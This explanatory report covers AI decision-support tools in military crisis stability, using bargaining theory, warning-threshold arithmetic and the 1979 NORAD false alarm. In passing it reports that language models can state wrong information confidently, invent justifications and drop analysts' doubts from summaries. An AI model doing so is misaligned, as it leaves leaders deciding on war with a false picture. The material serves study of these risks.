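# AI in Military Analysis: Effects on Peace and Crisis Stability

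## What military analysis tools do, and what makes a crisis stable

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers assessments, targets or options to a human decision-maker. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades. Recent ones use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly programs that learn patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. By early 2026, all US combatant commands (the large headquarters that direct American operations) held licences for one of them, the Maven Smart System, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Armies buy such tools to plan and fight faster. Whether the tools also make war more or less likely depends largely on their effect in a crisis, when two rivals have not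 yet started fighting and each is trying to work out what the other intends.

### From the sensor to the leader

In a hypothetical crisis, two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, claim the same small island. Red starts trucking troops to a port across the strait, where landing ships are gathering. Red says this is an exercise, and Blue's leaders want to know whether to believe it.

Blue's satellites, patrol aircraft, radars and listening posts produce far more material than its analysts can look at, so an image-recognition model screens the images first. Engineers trained it on photographs in which people had marked ships and vehicles, and it gives each object in a new photograph a label and a score, such as "landing ship, 0.8". Objects that score above a set threshold go to an analyst. A lower threshold catches more landing ships hidden by cloud or netting, but it also sends analysts more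 fishing boats. Early warning, the detection of signs of an attack or conflict before it begins, always involves this tradeoff between missed signs and false alarms. An engineer set Blue's threshold months ago, with no particular crisis in mind.

Another program fuses the reports. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, logistics records and social media among the streams that a decision-support system can take in and match in near real time. For Blue, this means recognising that a radar track, a photograph and an intercepted radio call all concern the same ship. A bad match makes one ship look like three, or makes a rumour that four outlets copied from each other look like four confirmations. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* explains that the US military guards against a related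 mistake in missile warning with a rule called "dual phenomenology", which requires two different information sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. Data may also never reach the software. In the two US planning processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined (the supply of artillery ammunition and the scheduling of air missions), writing the software was a smaller obstacle than getting figures out of individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

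Anomaly detection then compares the fused picture with a baseline, such as five years of traffic at the port. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a system that highlights unusual adversary behaviour for a senior commander, assesses the risk and suggests ways to deter the adversary. An anomaly is only a departure from the record, so Red's first large exercise in six years would raise the same flag as an invasion.

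Forecasting software also estimates the probability of future events, such as a 30 percent chance of a landing within two weeks. In a 2025 review of these systems, CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which analysts lack both accurate models and direct observations. A computer can calculate where a ballistic missile will hit, but whether Red's ships will sail depends on a decision that Red's president may not have made yet. Wars are also rare, so a model has few past cases to learn from, and a rival who knows that Blue is counting ships can put out decoys.

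By now Blue has several hundred reports. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt, condenses them into a page for the head of government. US forces already use chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis on deployment, according to CSET's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025). The summary may omit an analyst's doubts, so that "possibly bridging equipment, poor image" reaches the head of government as "bridging equipment". CSET's review also warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it.

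Finally, software drafts and ranks options. Blue might strike the port, reinforce the island, send a frigate, or use its hotline to Red. (A hotline is a confidence-building measure, an agreed step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals. Advance notice of exercises is another.) The ranking depends on the measure used. The strike will probably score higher on the chance of holding the island than on the chance of avoiding war.

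In a June 2025 paper on AI and nuclear escalation, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) sorts the functions of military analysis tools into three types. Descriptive systems organise data, predictive systems anticipate events and prescriptive systems recommend actions. SIPRI adds that the layout or wording of a purely descriptive display can still lead a decision-maker to an escalatory conclusion.

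This software does not fire weapons, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further order once a person has switched it on. US policy makes the same distinction. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They object that such software also shapes lethal decisions and can introduce errors, bias and escalation risks. The distinction is narrow in some cases. Once a human has approved a target, one US Army tool automatically sends the target data and fire orders to artillery units.

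### Stability, miscalculation and escalation

A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Blue's leaders value peace at 0, a war in which they strike first at −50, and a war in which Red strikes first at −100. If they think Red will strike with probability *p*, waiting has an expected value of −100*p* and striking has a value of −50, so striking looks better once *p* passes 0.5. If Red has missiles that would survive Blue's attack and hit back, the value of striking first might fall to −90, and striking would look better only once *p* passed 0.9.

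Strategists call the weapons that make this difference second-strike forces. These can survive an attack and still retaliate, and are chiefly submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers, together with the communications that carry the order. Analysis software therefore affects Blue's calculation in two ways. It informs Blue's estimate of *p*, and it may help Blue find Red's launchers, which makes a first strike look less dangerous. SIPRI expects that better AI-assisted search could lead a state to fear for its second-strike forces and feel pressure to use them early. It also thinks that key parts of technologically advanced states' forces will probably remain survivable in the near term, and that states with smaller arsenals, such as India, Pakistan and North Korea, have more reason to worry.

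Miscalculation is a decision to fight or escalate based on a wrong belief about the other side's intentions, strength or resolve. Blue miscalculates if it bombs the port because it mistakes an exercise for an invasion. Red miscalculates if it lands on the island because it wrongly believes Blue will not fight.

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and SIPRI follows the usual division into three kinds.

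- Deliberate escalation is intended. In 1917 Germany ordered its submarines to sink merchant ships without warning, in the hope of strangling the British war economy.
- Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act whose effect the actor did not foresee. In autumn 1950 US-led forces advanced north through Korea towards the Chinese border. Washington had considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it, and China sent in its army.
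- Accidental escalation follows from error or unauthorised action. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Few conflicts, however, have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, according to a 2024 commentary from CNAS, a Washington think tank. If that is right, analysis software probably matters most through its effect on the beliefs behind leaders' deliberate choices, and somewhat less through events escalating beyond their control.

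### When conventional and nuclear forces look alike

Suppose that Blue's image model finds a missile launcher on a forest road in Red's interior. The model labels the launcher correctly but doesn't identify the type of warhead, which is what Blue most needs to know. China's DF-26 missile reportedly comes in a single version that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, according to *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018). Russia and the United States both fly bombers and fighters that can carry either type of weapon. The paper calls such interactions between the nuclear and non-nuclear domains "entanglement". The term also covers shared bases, such as some American and Russian ports that host submarines both with and without nuclear weapons.

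A state can mistake nuclear weapons for conventional ones or the reverse, and *Is It a Nuke?* (Acton, 2020) gives historical examples of both errors. In 1962 the Soviet Union shipped about eighty coastal-defence cruise missiles to Cuba with nuclear warheads. US intelligence spotted the missiles but judged them conventional, so American invasion plans seriously underestimated the island's defences. In 2017 the United States flew B-1B bombers near Korea as a show of resolve. The aircraft had lost their nuclear role in 1994 and could no longer carry nuclear weapons, yet North Korea described one of the exercises as a "nuclear bomb dropping drill", though its statements may not reflect what it believed. In the clearest case of a wrong belief changing behaviour, the United States mistakenly thought during the 1973 Middle East war that Soviet nuclear warheads were on their way to Egypt. This belief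 helped to set off a US nuclear alert, which may in turn have prompted a Soviet one.

More photographs of the launcher would not necessarily help Blue. Acton finds that leaders who cannot tell whether a weapon is nuclear may assume that it is. If Blue instead assumes the weapon is conventional, it might destroy the launcher as part of a conventional fight and find that it has destroyed part of Red's deterrent. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton calls such an attack on Chinese missiles "extremely escalatory" from China's point of view. He worries more about confusion before launch than after it, partly because confusion before launch can last much longer, giving a state time to act on its mistake.

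Sensors pose the same problem, because they are part of nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. Until the mid-1980s, US early-warning satellites only detected launches of nuclear-armed missiles, but they now also support conventional missions, Acton writes in a study quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. Red might therefore blind one of Blue's satellites only to get its conventional missiles past Blue's defences, and Blue might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Acton and his colleagues call this "misinterpreted warning". They see a further risk in cyber espionage, because code that only collects intelligence can look like code meant to disable the system.

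These pathways are mostly theoretical. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has struck Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar. No nuclear use followed, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to see the strikes as preparation for a Ukrainian nuclear attack. Similar strikes between two nuclear powers could be interpreted differently.

### Decision time and trust in the machine

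Decision time is the interval between a warning and the moment a leader must act or lose the option. In the island crisis it runs to days, since ships need time to load and sail. With missiles in the air it can shrink to minutes, especially for states that plan to launch before the incoming warheads land. SIPRI says Russia and the United States have this posture, and puts China among the states that would take longer to launch because they usually store warheads apart from their launchers. But according to the Jamestown Foundation, a December 2025 Pentagon report assessed that China uses radars and infrared satellites that would let it launch a counterstrike before an enemy's first strike detonates.

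The time available also affects how well people can check a machine. SIPRI points out that even people who fully understand a system's logic may be unable to assess its output when the decision is urgent or the data are complex. Automation bias is following a machine's advice when it is wrong and the person could have known that. For example, a duty officer shows automation bias if the forecast of a landing jumps to 90 percent and the officer sends the warning up the chain of command without checking the weather report on the next screen, which rules out any crossing that night. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as when an officer who has watched Red hold four harmless exercises at the port dismisses a correct warning the fifth time. An officer who follows a generally good forecast that turns out wrong has made neither mistake if no information at hand contradicted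 it.

Some argue that these tools make war by misjudgement less likely because they give leaders better information. Writers for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argue that AI can lift the "fog of war" by processing and combining information. Others argue that the tools make such a war more likely because they shorten decision time, and SIPRI fears that the pace of AI-driven warfare could bring more misperception and overreaction. The same tool could have both effects. Blue might learn of the landing ships a day sooner but, knowing that Red has similar software, feel bound to respond a day sooner as well.

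The evidence is indirect because no government can run the same crisis twice, with and without the software. Theory can show which effects are possible but can't measure them. The historical record covers real leaders facing real stakes, but it offers few cases, nearly all older than the current tools, and includes no major war between nuclear-armed states. Forecasting tests can score a model against hundreds of conflicts, though they don't show how a president would use the forecasts. Trials in mediation and ceasefire monitoring take place in actual disputes, among people whose job is to stop the fighting. Commanders already use some systems in war, but mostly for targeting, and much of the information is classified. Experiments can isolate how a machine's advice affects one person, who usually risks nothing by being wrong. Wargames are structured exercises in which players act as states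 or commanders and their choices shape what follows, so they add an opponent who reacts. Researchers can now replace the players with language models and repeat a crisis as often as they like, but those games have no humans in them. Rules and procedures show what states have agreed to do, but not what they would do if an invasion seemed imminent.

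## The theory: better information against shorter decision time

### Why rational states fail to agree

War kills people, costs money and destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so both governments would have done better to accept the final terms at the start. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational governments nonetheless fail to reach such an agreement. Part of his answer is that they lack information, and this is the main theoretical argument that analysis tools could prevent wars.

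In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each, and both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of what is at stake. Both prefer peace at any division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, an interval Fearon calls the bargaining range. It always exists if the stakes are divisible and the leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake.

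The range of acceptable splits can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both $80. With these costs, no split is acceptable to both sides once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 140 percent. Some disagreement comes from patriotic wishful thinking, and some from two general staffs reaching different answers from the same complicated facts. Fearon sets both explanations aside, because fully rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate. That leaves private information, which is what each state knows about its own forces, plans and willingness to fight that the other does not.

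Private information alone does not explain war either, since both sides would gain by sharing it. Fearon argues that each side also has reasons to misrepresent it. A state may exaggerate its strength or determination to get a better deal, or hide its strength to keep the benefit of surprise. In early 1904 Russia's leaders believed that their forces would almost certainly beat Japan's, as did most European observers. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and it knew how far its own untested army had improved. It could not correct the Russians' estimate, because they had no reason to believe boasts about its army, and explaining its war plan would have helped them counter it. Russia refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan went to war.

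In July 1914 the hidden information was each government's willingness to fight. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. This was true, but Berlin discounted it. Three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany also hid how firmly it backed Austria, partly because its chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, did not want to look like the aggressor. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, by which time it was harder for Germany and Austria to back down.

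Fearon shows with a simple model that such a war can happen even when both sides agree about relative strength. Suppose that Red can seize part of what is in dispute, and Blue must then accept the loss or fight. Red does not know how willing Blue is to fight. Seizing more gives Red a larger gain if Blue accepts the loss, but it also makes Blue more likely to fight. Unless Red is very afraid of war, its best choice carries some risk of one. Blue can announce in advance that it will fight, but Red learns nothing from this, because Blue would gain from the same announcement even if it intended to back down. To be believed, Blue has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or staking its leader's reputation at home, and those acts can also raise the risk of war.

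### What analysis could and could not reveal

Analysis software is most directly useful for estimating hidden strength. It can help Blue work out from satellite images, logistics records and radio traffic how many landing ships Red has, how many are fit to sail and how much fuel has reached the port. If both sides' estimates of the outcome improve, the estimates should converge and the bargaining range should widen again. Software may also help with the disagreements that Fearon sets aside. Real staffs do get lost in complicated facts, and a program that checks their sums or runs the same campaign under different assumptions could narrow the gap between their estimates.

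Better information has to reach the side that is wrong to make war less likely. In 1904 that side was Russia. Japan's good intelligence had already helped it plan an effective offensive, and even better Japanese intelligence would not have corrected Russia's beliefs. AI tools also create new private information. Suppose Blue's software can track Red's missile launchers. Blue can't prove this without showing Red what to hide, so Red continues to overestimate how safe its forces are and bargains accordingly.

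Resolve is harder to determine. SIPRI adopts a distinction between puzzles, which analysts can solve by collecting and combining data, and mysteries, such as a rival's intentions or national resolve. It considers AI good at puzzles and poor at mysteries. Fearon's model gives another reason for pessimism, which applies however good the software is. If a bluffing government makes the same threats as a determined one, a language model given every speech by Red's president could not distinguish bluffing from resolve, because the speeches would be the same in both cases.

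Intercepted private conversations are more promising. A transcript of what Bethmann Hollweg told his assistant on 26 July 1914 would have shown London that he thought British support for Russia might be a counterbluff. But sometimes a government has no settled intention to discover. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, and that the way its interests and procedures will combine in a future crisis is "simply not fully determinable in advance".

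Software can also detect costly signals sooner. If Blue sends a brigade to the island to show that it will fight, Red's analysts should know within hours that Blue has done more than issue a statement. But Red would also expect to see a brigade there if Blue were preparing to attack, so Red may detect the move sooner and still not know why Blue made it.

More information does not help with a third cause of war in Fearon's account, the fear of a future shift in power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Red's chance of winning a war is 30 percent this year and 70 percent from next year on. Count control of the whole disputed area this year as worth 1, each later year as worth 90 percent of the year before, and Blue's losses from a war as 1. The area is then worth 10 in total, and fighting now is worth 6 to Blue (70 percent of 10, minus 1). If Blue does not fight, the most Red can offer is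 the whole area this year. From next year Red will be strong enough to demand 80 percent, which leaves Blue with only 2.8 in total (1 this year, plus 20 percent of the remaining 9). Red would promise to demand less, but once stronger it will have no reason to keep the promise, so Blue attacks now.

Both sides in this example know everything about each other, including that both want to avoid the losses of war. Fearon calls their situation a commitment problem. An accurate forecast of the shift would make war more likely if Blue would otherwise have underestimated how much relative strength it was about to lose. Fearon suggests that Red could sometimes avoid war by limiting its own new strength or transferring some of it to Blue. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to AI itself. It claims that commitment problems create a significant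 risk of pre-emptive war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Analysis tools would give a state a much smaller advantage, but a state that expects its rival to pull far ahead in them has a similar, weaker motive to attack first.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A large advantage from attacking first creates another commitment problem. In the $100 example, if whichever side attacks first wins 60 percent of the time, attacking is worth $40 to either side, so a peaceful split will last only if each gets at least $40. If the attacker wins 75 percent of the time, attacking is worth $55 to either side and no split will last, although both would still rather divide the money than fight.

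Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have caused wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 overestimated the benefits of attacking, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that summer, and they did not worry about moving second until late in the crisis. He thinks these advantages matter mainly because they leave less room to settle other disputes.

Schelling starts with a more everyday example. A man takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Each round of this reasoning seems to make shooting more likely, so that a small initial risk grows into a large one.

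Schelling tested that intuition with a game and found that it fails for perfectly rational players. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and being its victim −0.5. He also gave each player a known probability of attacking without good reason, for example through madness or an accident. If that probability is 0.2 on both sides, both hold back, and their fears about each other's fears change nothing. If it passes 0.5 on either side, both switch abruptly from holding back to attacking. As Fearon notes, Robert Powell argued in 1989 that no dynamic of reciprocal fear exists between rational adversaries.

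When Schelling gives the players imperfect warning systems, each side's fear does increase the other's. Each state must trade off missed attacks against false alarms, and a false alarm may lead it to attack. If Blue comes to think that Red is more dangerous, it will demand less evidence before acting. That makes a mistaken attack by Blue more likely, so Red demands less evidence too. Each response is sensible, but together they put both states in more danger.

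In Schelling's model, the two sides would be better off with less sensitive settings. They would do best with no system at all if they are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical systems. He sees little hope of enforcing such a bargain, because the setting is largely a rule about how long to wait and what risks to run in an emergency, which an inspector can't see by looking at Red's radar. Blue's rule would include the score above which its image model sends a photograph to an analyst.

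Schelling adds that better warning technology is not always stabilising, because some improvements may lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms. But a rich state may benefit from paying for its rival's alert system. He compares the two states to distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

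In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis described a slower version of the process, usually called the spiral model. One state arms because it feels insecure. Its neighbour sees the weapons but not the motive, and arms in turn. The first state takes this as evidence of hostility, and the two may end up at war although both wanted only safety. Fearon objects that this explanation is incomplete. If the first state did not expect its weapons to provoke a war, it miscalculated, and the model still has to explain why the two governments could not clear up the mistake by talking. His own account of private information and bluffing partly explains this, because a state planning an attack would also claim to want only safety, which makes such claims hard to trust.

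*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for Singapore's RSIS, applies the spiral to AI-supported warning. Its example is the exercises that China held around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te's inauguration. Taiwan detected the ships and aircraft, but the movements could have been a political signal, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. Governments tend to take precautions before they settle such questions, because precautions require less confidence than an interpretation does. The other side may then see extra surveillance as preparation for targeting, and consultations with allies as the formation of a coalition. Each side ends up reacting partly to the effects of its own measures. Phua argues that AI worsens this old problem by speeding up detection much more than judgement about intentions, which widens the gap between warning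 and understanding.

### When an alarm justifies an attack

In a footnote, Schelling gives a general rule for how likely an enemy attack must be before striking first is the better choice. Let *C* be how much worse off Blue is by striking than by waiting if Red was not going to attack, and let *D* be how much better off Blue is by striking than by waiting if Red was going to attack anyway. If the probability of an attack is *p*, striking gains Blue *pD* on average and loses it (1 − *p*)*C*, so Blue does better by striking when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *D*). In the island crisis in the previous section, *C* and *D* are both 50, so the threshold is 50 percent.

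Warning systems supply the estimate of *p*, but when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the sensor is accurate. In an invented example, the chance of a surprise attack by Red on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, and Blue has a sensor that detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 100,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean an attack only about 1 percent of the time, even though the sensor is right on 999 days out of 1,000.

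A second sensor of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, would confirm 980 of the real attacks but only about 100 of the false alarms. If both sensors raise an alert, the probability of an attack is therefore about 91 percent. A second report from the original sensor adds nothing if the same fault produced both reports. In practice, the errors of two sources are often partly related, since two radars may misread the same weather, or two programs may use the same satellite feed.

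| What Blue has received | Chance that Red is attacking |
|---|---|
| No alert yet | 0.001% |
| One alert | about 1% |
| A second report from the same sensor | about 1% |
| Two alerts, where one false alarm in ten fools both sensors | about 9% |
| Two alerts from fully independent sensors | about 91% |

The fourth row shows how much the result depends on the sensors being independent. A small overlap in what can fool them lowers it from 91 percent to 9. Software that combines reports therefore has to track where each one came from.

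Whether 91 percent is enough depends on the threshold. Suppose that peace is worth 0 to Blue, striking first −95 and being struck first −100. Blue's weapons would mostly survive a Red attack, so moving first gains Blue little. *C* is 95 and *D* is 5, so the threshold is 95 percent and Blue waits. Now suppose that Red acquires software that can find Blue's launchers, which lowers the value of being struck first to −130. *D* rises to 35 and the threshold falls to 73 percent. The same two alerts now lead a rational Blue to start a war, although Blue's sensors and Red's intentions have not changed and there is still a 9 percent chance that no attack was coming.

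Blue's own targeting software can also lower the threshold by making a Blue first strike more effective. If the software raised the value of striking first from −95 to −65, and being struck still cost Blue 100, then *C* would be 65, *D* would be 35 and the threshold would be 65 percent. If both sides acquired such software, the threshold would be 50 percent.

Decision time matters because it determines how many sensors Blue can wait for. Suppose that in a crisis Blue's leaders put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 100,000. A single alert then raises the probability of an attack to about 83 percent, which is below a 95 percent threshold but above a 73 percent one. If Blue has ten more minutes and an independent second sensor sees nothing, the probability falls to about 5 percent. The ten minutes help more than almost any improvement in the first sensor would. The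 result also depends heavily on Blue's starting estimate of 1 in 200, which rests on a judgement of Red's intentions, where software helps least.

The rule leaves out other options leaders have, such as raising alert levels, moving weapons to safety or telephoning the other side, each of which may be better than striking or doing nothing. The rule also assumes that a government can put numbers on the destruction of cities and would act on those numbers.

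### How AI could make the fear worse

SIPRI's 2025 analysis examines whether military AI adds new nuclear risks, increases existing ones or changes how escalation works. It focuses on systems outside the nuclear forces, which can still affect nuclear decisions because of entanglement. The paper considers how decision-support software and autonomous conventional weapons might each push a government towards using nuclear weapons.

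Time pressure is the best known of these effects. If Red's forces can find and hit targets faster, Blue has less time to respond. Missiles between neighbours such as India and Pakistan would arrive sooner than between more distant rivals, so in a crisis between the two SIPRI expects more pressure to retaliate quickly against what looks like a nuclear attack. States may also change their procedures in advance. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the worry that a government might expect to lose a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or authorise local commanders to launch if they lose contact with the capital. Either change would make a false alarm more dangerous in every later crisis.

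Opaque advice would be a problem even if leaders had plenty of time. SIPRI points out that a system whose reasoning nobody can follow may leave out context that would have changed the decision. In the worked example, a screen that shows "91 percent" looks the same whether the two sensors are independent or share a satellite feed. A leader who can't find out which is true can't tell a 91 percent risk from a 9 percent one. SIPRI therefore sees the main danger less as removing humans from the decision than as losing the conditions that make their judgement useful.

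SIPRI thinks conversational software makes the problem worse, because people easily overestimate a system they can question in ordinary language. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, apply this to decisions about whether to go to war, which they expect existing AI systems to influence soon. They argue that language models produce probable sequences of words and are not designed to find the truth, but that leaders may mistake the output for the result of careful, even ethical, deliberation. Leaders may then defer to it or use it to escape responsibility for the decision.

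The number of people who must approve a nuclear strike also matters. According to SIPRI, France, Russia and the United States let one leader order a strike, while China may require a collective decision. SIPRI recommends several layers of human authorisation as a safeguard against technical failure and bias. This safeguard is weaker if everyone in the chain reads the same summary, because the same error can mislead them all.

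Threats to second-strike forces lower the threshold for nuclear use, as the example showed, because they put pressure on the threatened state to use its weapons early. SIPRI expects that better tools may also embolden the other side to attack those forces. Some of the damage may come long before any crisis, as states enlarge their arsenals or widen the conditions under which they would use them. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 puts more emphasis on air attacks as grounds for nuclear use and explicitly includes drones, which SIPRI interprets as a response to drone incursions during the war in Ukraine. Wider conditions also give opponents more chances to misjudge what would trigger nuclear use.

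China's position shows how this may work for a state with a smaller arsenal than its main rival. SIPRI thinks one reason for China's nuclear build-up is probably doubt that its deterrent would survive advanced US conventional weapons, which SIPRI expects to become more autonomous. This is an outside view of Chinese motives that draws on an American think-tank report. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, by the Chinese scholars Li Bin and Tong Zhao with James Acton, describes dangers that AI would aggravate if it made attacks on sensors and command systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces easier or more attractive. China might then see an American operation as a threat to its deterrent, even if planners in Washington regarded the operation as conventional.

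Uncertainty about the rival's algorithms is the least discussed of these effects, although it follows from Schelling's model. He considers a version in which each side understands how the other's warning equipment works but can't see the instructions for interpreting its signals. Each side must guess those instructions, and the result is as bad as when each reacts to the other's settings. Software that learns from examples creates more uncertainty than written instructions do, because Blue can't inspect Red's model, and even Red's engineers may not know how it will respond to a situation that wasn't in its training data.

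AI for nuclear warning has a serious gap because there is no large set of data from real nuclear attacks to train it on. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that engineers would have to use simulated data, which raises the risk of hidden flaws, and that an adversary or third party might deliberately deceive the system. A state that suspects tampering may distrust its own warnings as well as its rival's.

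### Whether AI can buy time

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also gives the fullest set of replies. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner could "buy back time" for a decision-maker. A few extra minutes might allow deliberate reasoning instead of quick judgements under stress, and reduce the pressure to act on a false warning. In the worked example, the second sensor reports during those minutes.

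This reply is stronger for missiles than for slower crises. Once a missile is in the air, its flight time is fixed, so Red's software cannot take back the time Blue gains by detecting it earlier. In the island crisis, Red's planning software could let Red's ships sail sooner and cancel Blue's gain. Phua worries mainly about haste, but he accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and that delay is sometimes dangerous. He proposes keeping the early response reversible and out of sight where possible, so that a government can act on a warning without committing itself to one interpretation of it.

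The article also argues that many pessimistic accounts assume armed forces will behave foolishly. Militaries want equipment that works, test it strictly and dislike giving up control, above all over nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. Human operators also make mistakes when tired, angry or badly trained, and software might prevent some of them. These are reasons to doubt that a government would hand its early warning entirely to an algorithm. They give less reason to dismiss the risk of opaque advice, because a human in the loop can still follow a misleading summary.

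According to the article, an attacker trying to destroy second-strike forces would have to track every launcher across a large country at the same time and pass the locations to its weapons. By the time the weapons arrived, the launchers would have moved. Submarines are even harder to track, because small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily communicate through water. Even where submarines must pass through known straits, an attacker would need many sensors and better batteries, electronics and AI. If these obstacles hold, *D* stays small for the large nuclear powers. But the threshold depends on what leaders believe, so if Blue's government wrongly thinks that Red can find its launchers, its threshold falls as far as it would if Red could.

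According to the article, states that are less confident in their second-strike forces will probably take more risks with AI. A government that is sure its submarines would survive a first strike has little reason to automate its warning system, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted to do so. Schelling similarly argued that if retaliatory forces were invulnerable, there would be less need to react quickly to a possible false alarm. The states with the least margin for error may therefore adopt the riskiest tools.

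Trust may also change over time. In the article's conceptual model, users first tend towards automation bias, then towards algorithm aversion after disappointments or accidents, and finally learn what the technology can do. Some technologies skip the first stage. Algorithm aversion can also be dangerous in a crisis, if a government ignores software that has correctly identified a false alarm.

Theory can't establish whether the benefit or the harm is greater, because it can't establish the size of either. Suppose that sensors in the worked example report one after another and that Blue strikes as soon as it passes its threshold. At 95 percent, Blue needs three independent alerts, so it will attack by mistake on about one ordinary day in a billion. If Red's targeting software lowers the threshold to 73 percent, two alerts are enough, and the rate rises to one day in a million. If AI also cuts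 the false alarms from Blue's sensors tenfold, the rate falls to one day in 100 million, still ten times the original rate. If it cuts them a hundredfold, the rate falls to one day in 10 billion, a tenth of the original. No one knows which case is closer for any real pair of states, or how independent their sensors are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that AI in nuclear systems is too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on stability.

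## The historical record: alarms and misread warnings

Computers combined warning data long before the current AI tools, and declassified memos and official inquiries describe how those computers failed. These documents show what appeared on the screens, who checked it, what they checked it against and how long the check took. They can't show how likely an accidental nuclear war was, because historians can study only alarms that ended without nuclear use. Most of the well-documented alarms are American.

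### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters for missile warning in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same attack appeared on screens at the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400. They were part of a simulated attack that had somehow entered the live system.

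Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979 to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that accompanies *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a note by a White House military aide. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed problems within 60 seconds, because some sensors sent them data directly as well as through NORAD. The early-warning satellites, which detect the heat of missile engines, were working normally and had detected no launches. Radars that should have been tracking more than 200 submarine-launched missiles had also detected none. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, an emergency call one level below the one that includes the president, and its participants rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD's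 assessment came after eight minutes.

Ten fighters had already taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) adds that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. His account dates from the same month, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

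The cause of the failure is uncertain, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that his investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD stopped testing software on the live system and built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to the congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981).

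The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". A senior State Department adviser considered the US reply insulting. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond to it. The official who answered could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

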